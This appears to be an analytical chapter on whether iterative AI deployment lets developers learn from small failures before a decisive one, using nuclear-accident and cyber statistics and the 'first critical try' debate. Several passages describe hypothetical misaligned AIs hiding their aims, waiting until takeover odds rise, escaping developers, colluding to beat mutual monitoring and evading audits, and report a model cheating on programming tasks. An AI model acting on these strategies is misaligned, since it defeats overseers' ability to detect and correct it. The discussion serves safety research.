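Learning from smaller failures helps less when the tail is heavy. If one death were enough for people to learn from a failure, the expected number of warnings would rise tenfold, to about 89,000, with an exponent of 0.5, but only from five to nine with an exponent of 0.1. Deaths are also a crude measure, since people could permanently lose control of AI without anyone dying immediately.

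The calculation treats each failure as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. But a more capable AI may do more harm through the same kind of mistake, so an exponent estimated from old models could understate the risk of severe failures in new ones. Timing also matters, because there is almost no time to investigate each of 37 warnings if they arrive within a month instead of over 37 years.

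### When the middle is missing

A bimodal distribution has two clusters, here small failures and total ones, with little between them. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 small failures a year and separately have a 1% chance each year of causing a total failure. On average, about 100,000 small failures will come before the total one, over ten times as many as under the power law with an exponent of 0.5. But if the total failure has a different cause, as some critics of iterative deployment argue, developers could learn from all the small failures, fix them, and still face a 1% chance of total failure the following year.

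The strategy requires small failures to share a cause with the large ones, or at least pass through some of the same steps, so counting warnings is not enough to judge it.

A developer that has seen thousands of small failures and no medium-sized ones would struggle to tell from that record alone which severity distribution it faces. The distribution may have a thin tail, in which case large failures are extremely unlikely. It may instead have a gap where medium-sized failures would be, with large failures beyond it. A power law could fit the small failures very well in either case, but its forecast would be badly wrong if there were a gap.

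### Nuclear accidents and dragon kings

Nuclear power is a real case to compare with these shapes. The industry has run reactors for decades and investigates its accidents, a few of which have been enormous. Didier Sornette, who studies risk at ETH Zurich, argued in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) that some disasters are outliers with a mechanism of their own, rather than just the far end of a power law. He called them "dragon kings" and held that smaller events do not reveal the mechanism. He associated them with tipping points, and thought people might therefore learn to recognise the symptoms of a tipping point in advance.

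Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, looked for such outliers in 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014. They included any event at a nuclear energy facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. To make the accidents comparable, they gave each a cost in dollars, including damage, evacuation and clean-up, plus $6 million per death. Their main analysis used accidents costing at least $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported.

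The number of these accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards, dropped significantly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and then levelled off at roughly one accident a year worldwide. Severity changed soon after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

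An exponent of 0.55 is extreme by the standards of most industries. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), a short paper on a larger set of 216 events, puts the chance that a $20 million accident grows to over $1 billion at almost 10%. The power-law formula gives a similar 12%. Yet in the illustration with AI deaths, the same exponent would allow about 22,000 warnings. A heavy tail like that of nuclear power would not by itself make iterative deployment fail, though a dragon king might.

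The evidence for dragon kings is strongest in the data on radiation released. Wheatley and his co-authors had only 15 events large enough for this test. Eleven fitted a power law. The other four (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union) formed a tight cluster, each with a release at least 100 times larger than any of the eleven. A model with a separate cluster fitted significantly better than one without (p = 0.04). The corresponding test on costs gave p-values around 0.1, and there were too few cost data to describe a separate regime with any confidence.

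Fifteen data points are very few to support a claim about a hidden mechanism. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, a 2015 paper on tests for outliers, also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but notes that the shape of the data weakens its tests. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, had already called the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are so scarce. Pazsit and Avdic (2026), in *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, found in two newer databases that the severity of nuclear events may follow a power law. That would be consistent with there being no dragon kings, but a power law over most of the range doesn't rule out a different pattern among the most severe events.

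#### Did learning make the worst accidents worse?

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette observed that safety improvements in complex systems often suppress small accidents but make extreme ones larger or more frequent, and asked whether this had happened after Three Mile Island. In the 2016 paper they went further, writing that past reforms had "apparently spawned" dragon kings. If so, this would weaken the case for iterative deployment, because developers could learn from each modest failure and make the catastrophic ones worse.

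The data do not show this. Removing moderate accidents makes the tail heavier even if the number of disasters stays the same. If engineers prevent 900 of 1,000 small accidents and one disaster still happens, the disaster's share of all accidents rises from about 0.1% to 1%, but nobody is in more danger. The change in the tail also depends on very few events. In the 2017 version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Those two accidents happened in the Soviet Union and Japan, whereas the American regulator led the best-known reforms after Three Mile Island.

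Wheatley and Sornette later reached a more favourable view of the industry's learning. With new colleagues they built a database of about 900 events, which *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes as much better in quality than the earlier one. The tail was still heavy, and three accidents accounted for about 80% of the total cost. But in a companion paper, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), they also used near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but, partly by luck, did not. They added up estimates of how likely each near miss had been to end in damage to the reactor core, and found that the yearly chance of core damage in American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island.

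However, Rose and Sweeting (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found little or no learning, depending on which database they used. They counted actual accidents, which are so few that only a very strong trend would show. Near misses are more common, but using them requires models of how close each came to disaster, and those models can leave out ways for things to go wrong. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that official American models left out 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010.

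All three of the largest nuclear accidents had a forerunner, which is perhaps the most useful finding for iterative deployment. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one did at Three Mile Island two years later. A reactor at Leningrad lost coolant in a fuel channel in 1975 and released radiation for a month, 11 years before Chernobyl. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and cut off its outside power, a milder version of what a tsunami did to Fukushima. These disasters may have been outliers in size, but an important part of each one had happened before. However, hundreds of other minor events led to nothing, and it is much easier to pick out the forerunner after the disaster.

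### Small cyber attacks as a guide to large ones

The case for learning about large events from small ones looks better in cyber insurance. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) noted in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* that only 24 cyber events in 30 years had been large enough to count as catastrophes, too few to fit a distribution. They therefore looked for "cyber kittens", events that hit at least two organisations but cost less than $1 billion. They found more than 150 by using an AI model to read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024.

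The researchers could not determine the full economic cost from the claims, so they ranked events by number of victims. All four of the period's known catastrophes were in the top ten. A power law was a plausible fit, and an event ten times larger was five to seven times less likely, which corresponds to an exponent between about 0.7 and 0.85. They extrapolated that an event 100 times larger than the period's biggest would occur about once every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

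Insurers could absorb the losses from a tail like that. But Henderson and colleagues assume that small and large events come from the same distribution, and no event of the size they forecast has yet occurred to test this. The claims data also end in 2024, so they cannot show how later AI models have affected the frequency or size of attacks.

### When learning keeps up with the danger

A fixed distribution leaves out what developers learn from one release to the next. Let p be the chance that the first release causes a decisive failure, and suppose that each later release has r times the chance of the one before. Greater capability raises r, and learning lowers it. If a new system would be 1.5 times as likely as the last to cause a decisive failure had developers learned nothing, and learning cuts that chance by 40%, then r is 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9.

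If the first release has probability p of decisive failure and each later release carries r times the risk of the one before, the risks add up as p + pr + pr² and so on. When r is below 1, this sum approaches p/(1 − r). Suppose p is 0.1%. If r is 0.8, the total risk stays below 0.5% however many releases follow. If r is 1, the total reaches about 2% after 20 releases and keeps rising. If r is 1.3, the total after 20 releases is about 48%, and the twentieth release alone carries a risk of nearly 15%.

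This is the clearest mathematical argument for iterative deployment. A developer does not need to reduce the risk of any release to zero, as long as it learns faster than the danger grows. But if the danger would otherwise double with each system, learning has to remove more than half of it every time, for as long as releases continue.

The learning also has to reduce the chance of a decisive failure. If small and decisive failures have separate causes, fixing the small ones does not lower r, which then grows as fast as the systems become more dangerous. Every developer's releases add to the total risk. Five companies with 20 releases each, at a constant risk of 0.1% per release, would together run a risk of about 10%.

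### What a clean record proves

If developers could measure r, they could stop as soon as it rose above 1, but they can learn very little about it from the absence of disaster. The chance that the first ten releases pass without a decisive failure is 96% on the dangerous path, where r is 1.3, and 99.6% on the safe path, where r is 0.8. These chances are so close that ten releases without a decisive failure hardly help anyone tell the two paths apart.

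Even if the risk stays constant, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. If each release had a 14% chance of disaster, 20 comparable releases would still all avoid disaster about 5% of the time. By the usual 5% threshold, 20 clean releases therefore rule out only risks above about 14% per release. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean releases, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. At the pace of the four ChatGPT models in OpenAI's simulation study, 300 releases would take about 50 years, and the first and last models would no longer be meaningfully comparable.

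Decisive failures pose a further difficulty because survivors never observe one. Imagine many worlds like ours. In half of them, each release carries a 0.1% chance of ending human control for good, and in the other half, a 10% chance. After 20 releases, people would still be in control in 98% of the safer worlds and 12% of the others, and all of them would see the same record of no decisive failures. Whether they may treat their own survival as evidence that they live in a safer world is disputed, since they could not have observed anything else. Either way, it would be a mistake for them to take comfort from that record. They can learn more from near misses and bounded failures, which they can observe.

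Software engineers have faced a milder form of this problem. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much testers can prove about a program by running it and waiting for it to fail. They found that if testers know only that a program has run for a certain time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again. The usual requirement for critical systems on airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to run the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

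Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to methods of development. If a method has produced a safe system n times out of n, and there is no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the next system has about a 4.5% chance of being unsafe. This is lower than the cautious upper limit of 14% because it is a best guess.

Finding and fixing faults improves these odds, but with diminishing returns. Engineers tend to find and remove the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In tests of one military-style command system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce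 a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad the new one might be.

AI companies have one advantage over those testers, which is the scale of use. If 500 million conversations pass without a particular failure, the usual upper limit on its rate is about six in a billion conversations. That is strong evidence about faults that occur at random across conversations, but weak evidence about a model that would misbehave only when it had much more to gain. Even a billion conversations may not include a single comparable trial of that risk.

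A clean safety record is most useful where each failure is bounded and future conditions resemble current ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a release method for self-driving cars that engineers have built on this basis. The method, called "confidence bootstrapping", is a mathematically explicit form of staged release. A company starts with little driving to keep the early risk small, and safe operation gradually justifies more. When the software changes, though, engineers can carry over the old evidence only by making further assumptions, such as that the new version is an improvement. AI developers have to make a similar assumption with every new model, where the change is much larger.

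### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Counting failures wastes information, because a test in which nothing went wrong may still have come close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this information to try to predict from a small test whether a model would do something harmful once people sent it vastly more requests.

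A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same request. It may refuse to give instructions for making a poison on almost every attempt, but give a useful answer once in 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a useful answer for each request in the test, either from the model's own probabilities for each word or by repeating the request many times. They use the ten requests with the highest probabilities to see how the maximum grows with the number of requests. After a suitable transformation, the points lie close to a straight line, and the researchers extend this line to the much larger number of requests expected after release.

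Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous of 100 requests draws a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts. The method would then predict that the worst of 10,000 requests succeeds about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could therefore predict harmful answers even if none appeared in the test.

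In one set of trials, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. The requests sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. In a broader comparison on the single worst request, the method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk, an error that gives a developer false confidence, in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones, underestimated it in 72%.

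They also tried the method on misaligned behaviour. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

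The method could extend OpenAI's simulations of deployment to rarer failures. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it can act. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations only up to a factor of 1,000, while popular models receive billions of requests. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas in real use attackers adapt to each model.

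For decisive failures, the more important limit is that the developer must first name the behaviour and be able to recognise it in a test. The forecast also covers only how often the behaviour happens, not how much harm it does. A developer could know to within a factor of ten how often a model tries to copy itself and still not know whether the thousandth attempt would be worse than the first.

### How severe recorded AI incidents have been

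Several groups collect reports of harm from AI, and in 2026 researchers began to study them statistically. Most of the recorded harm is minor, at least where anyone has rated its severity consistently. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of incidents with self-driving vehicles were negligible or minor, and only three were "substantial". The number of incidents had stabilised. Weighting them by severity gave a slight upward trend, but this was not statistically significant, and there were too few serious cases to learn much from the weighting.

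The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers a wider range of harms, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 incidents from it. The largest group, 567, involved malicious use, and another 314 involved failures or limitations of the AI. Each incident has 30 severity ratings from 0 to 5, for different harms and for direct and indirect effects. The ratings show that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not how many times worse, so they can't be used to calculate an exponent. A scale with a top score also hides the tail. For example, the international scale for nuclear events stops at 7, but Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette calculated that Fukushima would have needed a score between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

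*RiskNet* (2026) groups news reports into a dataset of 54,386 separate AI incidents. The number of reports per incident follows a power law, with a few incidents getting huge coverage and most getting hardly any. But the number of reports measures attention rather than severity. A celebrity deepfake may get more coverage than a faulty medical system that harms hundreds of patients.

The databases also depend on what becomes public. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) treats such reports as reasonable material for studying kinds of harm, but lists reporting bias among their main limitations. Failures inside AI companies enter the databases only if the company discloses them or someone outside notices. These failures may reveal the most about later systems, since companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else does.

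Better records would help with all of this, but they could not determine the shape of the far tail. Suppose researchers had complete data on 100 AI failures that each killed at least 100 people, and estimated an exponent of 0.5. Statistical uncertainty would put the exponent between about 0.4 and 0.6, which implies between 1,400 and 55,000 expected warnings before the decisive failure. With 15 failures, the number Wheatley and his co-authors had for radiation, the range would be from about 90 warnings to nearly 900,000.

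Even that assumes that one power law holds from 100 deaths to 8 billion, a factor of 80 million. The incidents on record are a mixture of car crashes, fraud, deepfakes and biased decisions, mostly involving systems much weaker than the ones that worry people. If a decisive failure would happen in some other way, it belongs to a different distribution, and recording more car crashes would not help estimate its probability.

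## The argument that the decisive failure allows no second try

Critics of iterative deployment accept that developers learn from small failures. They object that a decisive failure would leave nobody able to learn from it, and that experience with weaker systems will not be enough to prevent it.

### From existential risk to the first critical try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a general form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by going through many of them. Bostrom argued that this approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for existential risks. People would have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention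 before it had harmed anyone. One of his examples was a superintelligent AI whose makers mistakenly gave it the wrong goals.

Nobody can learn from an existential disaster after it happens, but this does not by itself rule out iterative deployment, because people may be able to learn from smaller events first. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that small meteor impacts help people estimate how likely a species-destroying one is. He thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent, and the dispute over AI is largely about whether it has one.

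Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, applied the argument to AI in 2022. He wrote that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He argued that they can gather information from systems too weak to kill everyone, but that a bad enough mistake with a stronger system would leave no one alive to learn from it.

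Yudkowsky did not claim that aligning such a system was impossible. He thought that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, they would learn within a century which ideas work. He worried that they would have no retries and would also face a deadline, because he expected about five other groups to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first group that had it.

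Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish a time Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, from a time After, when it would succeed if it tried. Developers have to align the AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement, they compare this problem to testing whether your co-worker Bob would make a good dictator. You could make him the pretend dictator of a town, but the townspeople would watch him and could still throw him out, so even if he behaved well, you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

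### The premises

The argument against relying on iterative deployment has three premises.

1. Some AI system, or some group of systems, will be able to cause a decisive failure.
2. Nobody will be able to correct a failure at that level.
3. What developers learn from weaker systems will not carry over well enough to make that system safe.

These premises do not establish how likely disaster is. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in 2024 that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might contain a deadly poison. You would not learn from the mistake, but you drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. The first critical try with AI is frightening only if there is a reasonable chance that the AI is misaligned. Ordinary training may also turn out to produce safe systems, in which case developers were never in danger but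 had no way of knowing it.

### Whether any AI will be able to take over

Carlsmith defines a critical try in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, roughly an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Once an AI has this advantage, human survival depends on what it chooses to do, because nobody could stop it.

In the usual version of the argument, a single AI gains this ability. Carlsmith thinks this is not inevitable and that people should work to prevent it. If power stays spread across many people and systems, and defences keep improving, a badly misaligned AI could still do great harm but could not take over alone. There would be no first critical try of this kind.

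However, good defences against a very capable AI may depend on other AIs. For example, a company attacked by a superhuman hacker may need a superhuman AI to protect its computers. If the AIs that are supposed to restrain one another cooperate instead, they could together have a decisive advantage that none of them has alone. Carlsmith thinks this situation is harder to avoid and likely to arise eventually if AI development continues unabated. People could delay it by keeping AIs from communicating unmonitored, or by relying more on defences that are not AI agents, such as tools whose properties humans can check.

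AIs could also overwhelm people without coordinating. A war or natural disaster might give many misaligned AIs the same opportunity at once, or one AI's attempt to seize power might prompt others to try. Timing matters a great deal. If two AIs escape from their developers a few days apart, people may have to deal with both at once, but if the escapes are six months apart, people may have contained the first and learned from it before the second gets out.

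The argument against iterative deployment is strongest when a single AI could take over, because a fault in that one system would be enough. When takeover requires several AIs, all the necessary ones have to be misaligned, and a single aligned one might raise the alarm. But this protection only works if the AIs are really different from one another. Carlsmith counts copies of a model that work towards the same goals as one agent, so a company that runs a million copies of a model does not have a million independent safeguards. AIs from different companies could also share a fault if the companies train them in similar ways.

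Yudkowsky and Soares object that any scheme in which AIs police each other still gets only one real test. That is true, but a scheme that fails only when several things go wrong together can survive some mistakes, unlike one that relies on a single AI's goodwill.

Some of the book's opponents accept that AI could become this dangerous. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote a critical response called *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In the discussion below it, he agreed that once AI models are deeply built into the world's infrastructure, they could do damage up to extinction if all of them suddenly turned malicious at the same time. He disagrees with the book about whether people would see smaller failures first.

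There may also be no single decisive moment. One reader told Carlsmith that people could lose control without any AI gaining a decisive advantage, by starting a process they cannot or will not stop. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be an example. People would have plenty of chances to learn from such a process, so the danger would be that they fail to use them.

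### Whether failure at that level is always final

A decisive failure is final by definition, but an AI's attempt to cause one might not succeed. As Carlsmith notes, the ability to take over is a matter of degree. Suppose three successive systems would have a 1%, 10% and 50% chance of success. If the second one tries, people will probably survive and have a very clear warning.

A misaligned AI might not try at those odds. One participant in the discussion with Barak gave the example of an AI whose chance of success rises by one percentage point a day and which acts only when that chance reaches 23%. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days, and on the 23rd it makes its first attempt. The danger grew every day, but the AI's good behaviour gave the developers no warning of it.

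The developers might provoke an earlier attempt by deceiving the AI about its chances of success. If they made it overestimate those chances by five percentage points, it would act on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. They would probably get their warning, but at a risk that nobody would accept for a nuclear reactor.

A misaligned AI might also have reasons not to wait. It might expect a later model with different goals to replace it, so a 10% chance of success now could be better than none later. Barak adds that there will be many copies of many companies' models, and that people might detect some of them trying to escape even if every copy had calculated correctly whether to try. He finds it hard to believe that an AI already running a decent-sized company it could use for its own ends would keep pretending to be loyal so that its successor could take over the world.

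His critics replied that an AI might be willing to wait if its successors shared its goals. It might even help pass its goals on, because developers use models to produce training data for later models. Nobody knows how much goals will differ from one generation of misaligned AI to the next. If they differ a lot, people can expect some premature attempts and can learn from them.

### Succeeding first time without a full rehearsal

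People who have to succeed the first time may still be able to learn beforehand. Carlsmith gives the example of Apollo 11, which landed people on the Moon at the first attempt because engineers had practised in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough. Two months earlier, Apollo 10 had rehearsed nearly everything except the landing. In his account, the first critical try with AI is especially worrying because of the further claim that no low-stakes rehearsal will be similar enough.

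Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers sometimes get things right the first time, as with space probes that nobody can bring back for repair. But they think this takes robust tools and strong theories, and they believe AI researchers lack both. They also argue that even a very good theory can fail outside the conditions in which people have tested it. In their example, scientists who know only Newton's mechanics have to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. Thousands of observations would support their calculations, and the delivery would still fail. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would have needed remarkable courage to forbid the launch because of them.

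The example is a good reason not to treat a large quantity of evidence as sufficient, but it gives less support to the claim that people cannot learn beforehand. Physicists discovered relativity without flying anywhere near the speed of light, because they took small anomalies seriously and had decades to think about them. The lesson for AI developers would be to investigate minor misbehaviour they don't understand, and to wait until they can explain it.

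Nuclear weapons tests offer examples of both correct and mistaken predictions. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which Bostrom calls the first man-made existential risk. Ignition was physically impossible, but the people involved could hardly run a trial to find out, so they had to rely on calculations, which were right. In 1954, American scientists underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, the country's first full-scale test of a thermonuclear bomb. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that they expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that the more common form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal. The fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

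These physicists had a far better theory of bombs than anyone has of large neural networks. They survived Castle Bravo and corrected the theory, so the test was a bounded failure that people learned from. If they had made the same kind of error about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they would have had no chance to correct it.

### Studying dangerous behaviour in weaker systems

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn a good deal beforehand, because researchers can build small versions of the failures they fear and see which methods prevent them. He thinks the lack of a second try makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists, because nothing forces a company to finish this research before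 it builds the dangerous system.

In a December 2022 debate with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano described an experiment in which researchers train an AI under an overseer that corrects it whenever it cheats. They also leave it a way to disable the overseer that only a fairly capable AI could use, and then make the AI more capable in steps. If the AI behaved well until it was able to disable the overseer, and then did so without any earlier failed attempts, the researchers would have produced a harmless version of the sudden betrayal that critics expect. They could then test ways of preventing it.

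Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly do this kind of study on reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in ways its developers did not intend. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well only to gain power later. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that researchers could study it beforehand, if it turned out to be a real problem.

He also proposed a useful rule for deciding which lessons to trust, which is to prefer methods that have no particular reason to fail just as failure becomes catastrophic. Training an AI on human ratings doesn't meet this standard, because the ratings may work well until the AI surpasses the people who give them, which is also about when it becomes most dangerous. Christiano acknowledged that a fix of this kind could pass every test on weaker systems and fail only beyond human level.

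Alfour expected methods to break when AIs moved from the laboratory into the world. For example, an AI with internet access could keep notes outside its neural network, where tools for inspecting the network would miss them. AI agents have since begun to work routinely with files and websites. This change came while developers could still correct their models, as OpenAI did with its long-running model in 2026. That supports Christiano's side on this change, but it does not show that every important change will come early.

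#### Why a fake opportunity is a poor test

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a more fundamental objection. Researchers could trick an AI into believing it has a chance to take over, and train it not to take that chance, but this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. A stronger one that has found or built a real escape route would understand its situation in detail, and its developers would be relying on training they had tested only on AIs they could fool.

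Researchers might instead try to create the internal state that a real opportunity would produce in the AI. To know they had succeeded, they would need a correct theory of how the AI thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that only a real opportunity would fully test this theory. An AI may also change a great deal as it becomes more intelligent, or build successors that work differently inside.

They are right that no safe test can include a real chance of takeover. But every test differs from real use in some way, and most of the differences do not matter. A participant in the discussion with Barak observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Gaining the ability to take over may change very little for an AI that has no wish for power, but it changes a great deal for one that has been hiding such a wish. The strength of the objection therefore depends heavily on how often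 training produces such hidden aims, which is partly an empirical question.

Misaligned AIs become harder to study as they get better at hiding their aims. Suppose, on an invented scale of ability, that they can reliably conceal them from level 6 upwards and could take over from level 8. Researchers can study only those below level 6, but their methods have to work up to level 8 and beyond. The AIs that researchers catch are also the ones that hid badly, so they may be poor evidence about the ones that researchers miss. Another participant, who raised this problem with Barak, still thought that people would probably be able to study such AIs in advance, but he worried that developers would do it badly if progress was fast.

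Deliberate deception appears only once an AI is capable enough to attempt it. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after deception does, when the AI may already be trying to look safe. Developers would have to predict these problems, provoke them early and solve them in a way that still worked later. His estimate of half assumes that deception falls in the middle of the order in which the problems appear, and there is no evidence for that assumption.

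### Many tries, a few or none

Barak disagrees that there will be one great test. In his version of the story about Bob, Bob starts as an intern, becomes a manager, and may eventually be the real mayor of a town and then the governor of a province. Each of the many versions of Bob has more power than the last. For him to betray everyone without warning, every version would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. Barak instead expects progressively larger failures that people will be able to learn from. If it ends badly, he thinks people will have "had many shots and missed them all". He also argues that as AI improves, people will have better AI tools for defence and safety research.

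The reply is that moving gradually from Before to After still means crossing from one to the other. Fixing a hundred failures in weaker systems is a success only if the fixes, or the lessons from them, also work on the system that could take over. Barak answers that developers never need to make one big leap, because they apply lessons from the first n systems to the next one, which is only slightly different. How safe that is depends on how much changes at each step, and on whether any step takes an AI past the point where it would benefit from hiding or attacking.

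An intermediate view is that slow progress gives people a limited number of tries. If capabilities jump suddenly, they get none. If capabilities grow over several years, people can learn from some failures before one could be decisive, but the problem changes as the AIs improve. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, estimated that a three-year period with nearly human-level AIs, before any were obviously superintelligent, would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely. This estimate is one person's judgement and isn't based on a model. A reduction of that size would lower a 60% risk to 20%, for example, which is a very large improvement but still leaves a terrible risk.

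Extra tries on weaker systems help only if the lessons also work on the decisive one. Suppose each serious failure gives people a 30% chance of finding a solution to the underlying problem. Three failures then give them a 66% chance, and ten give them 97%. But if there is also a 50% chance that no lesson from weaker systems will work on the decisive one, ten failures give them only a 49% chance of success, and even a hundred could not raise it above 50%.

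This is why both sides can accept that progress will be gradual and still disagree about the danger. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, told Barak that he too expected fairly continuous progress, but thought it would be so fast that no AI would be caught seriously trying to seize power before such an attempt succeeded. A gradual process that takes 18 months may leave time for only one or two cycles of failure, diagnosis and retraining.

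### Catching misalignment before wide release

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, takes the trial-and-error approach further in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given training method will work, so he wants developers to become very good at noticing when one has failed.

A developer starts with a model trained to predict text and trains it further to be helpful and honest. At several points, staff audit it with many largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again using what they learned. They release the model only when the signs stop appearing, and keep monitoring it afterwards. If attempts keep failing in the same way,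 they change plans and explain publicly why alignment looks so hard.

In a modest example Bowman gives from Anthropic's own work, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and changes to its training partly reduced the cheating. The plan depends on two hypotheses: that the cycle will usually end after fairly few attempts, and that a model that then shows no warning signs is very likely to be aligned. Bowman says Anthropic is not certain of either.

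The proposal challenges the premise that lessons will not carry over. Developers who audit the same model they intend to use do not have to infer its character from a weaker predecessor. They also make their mistakes before the model has much power. This is still iteration, and it is clearly better than waiting for customers to report problems.

The audit is still a test, and the model might act differently when it had a real opportunity. Bowman answers that a misaligned model would have to get past all the methods at once. Six independent checks that each missed 30% of misaligned models would together miss fewer than one in a thousand. But the checks may fail on the same models. If 5% of misaligned models had some property that defeated all six, the checks would together miss at least 5%, however good they were on the rest.

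#### What it means when a model finally passes

Repeating the cycle creates another difficulty, because a long series of rejected models suggests that the one finally accepted is more likely to be misaligned. Suppose that the checks catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and that the developer keeps training until a model passes. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, the developer will need about two attempts on average, and about 5% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 95% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the developer will need about ten attempts on average, and about 49% of the models that pass will be misaligned.

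This calculation treats the attempts as independent. In practice, the developer changes the training each time, which may fix the real problem or may just teach the model to get past the checks. Bowman recognises this danger. He thinks a developer with a full set of excellent checks might safely repeat the cycle thousands of times, but with only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of attempts could lead to failure.

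He wants teams to test the checks by building misaligned models that are as good as possible at evading them. If a team succeeds, the checks need improvement, but a team's failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many more ways than any team can try.

Bowman limits the proposal to early AGI at about the level of human experts. In 2025 he argued that such a model would struggle to evade the checks, partly because it would have to tell real opportunities from artificial ones and keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. Both obstacles have since weakened, as models have become better at recognising tests and, according to AISI, harder to monitor.

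Bowman expects both hypotheses to start to fail for systems that are substantially better than people at reasoning. He hopes that well-aligned AIs from the earlier stage will be doing much of the safety research by then. This could help a great deal, but the carry-over problem would return. These AIs would have to develop methods on systems that cannot take over and apply them to systems that can, and people would have to trust their work without being able to check all of it.

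### What evidence would change the odds

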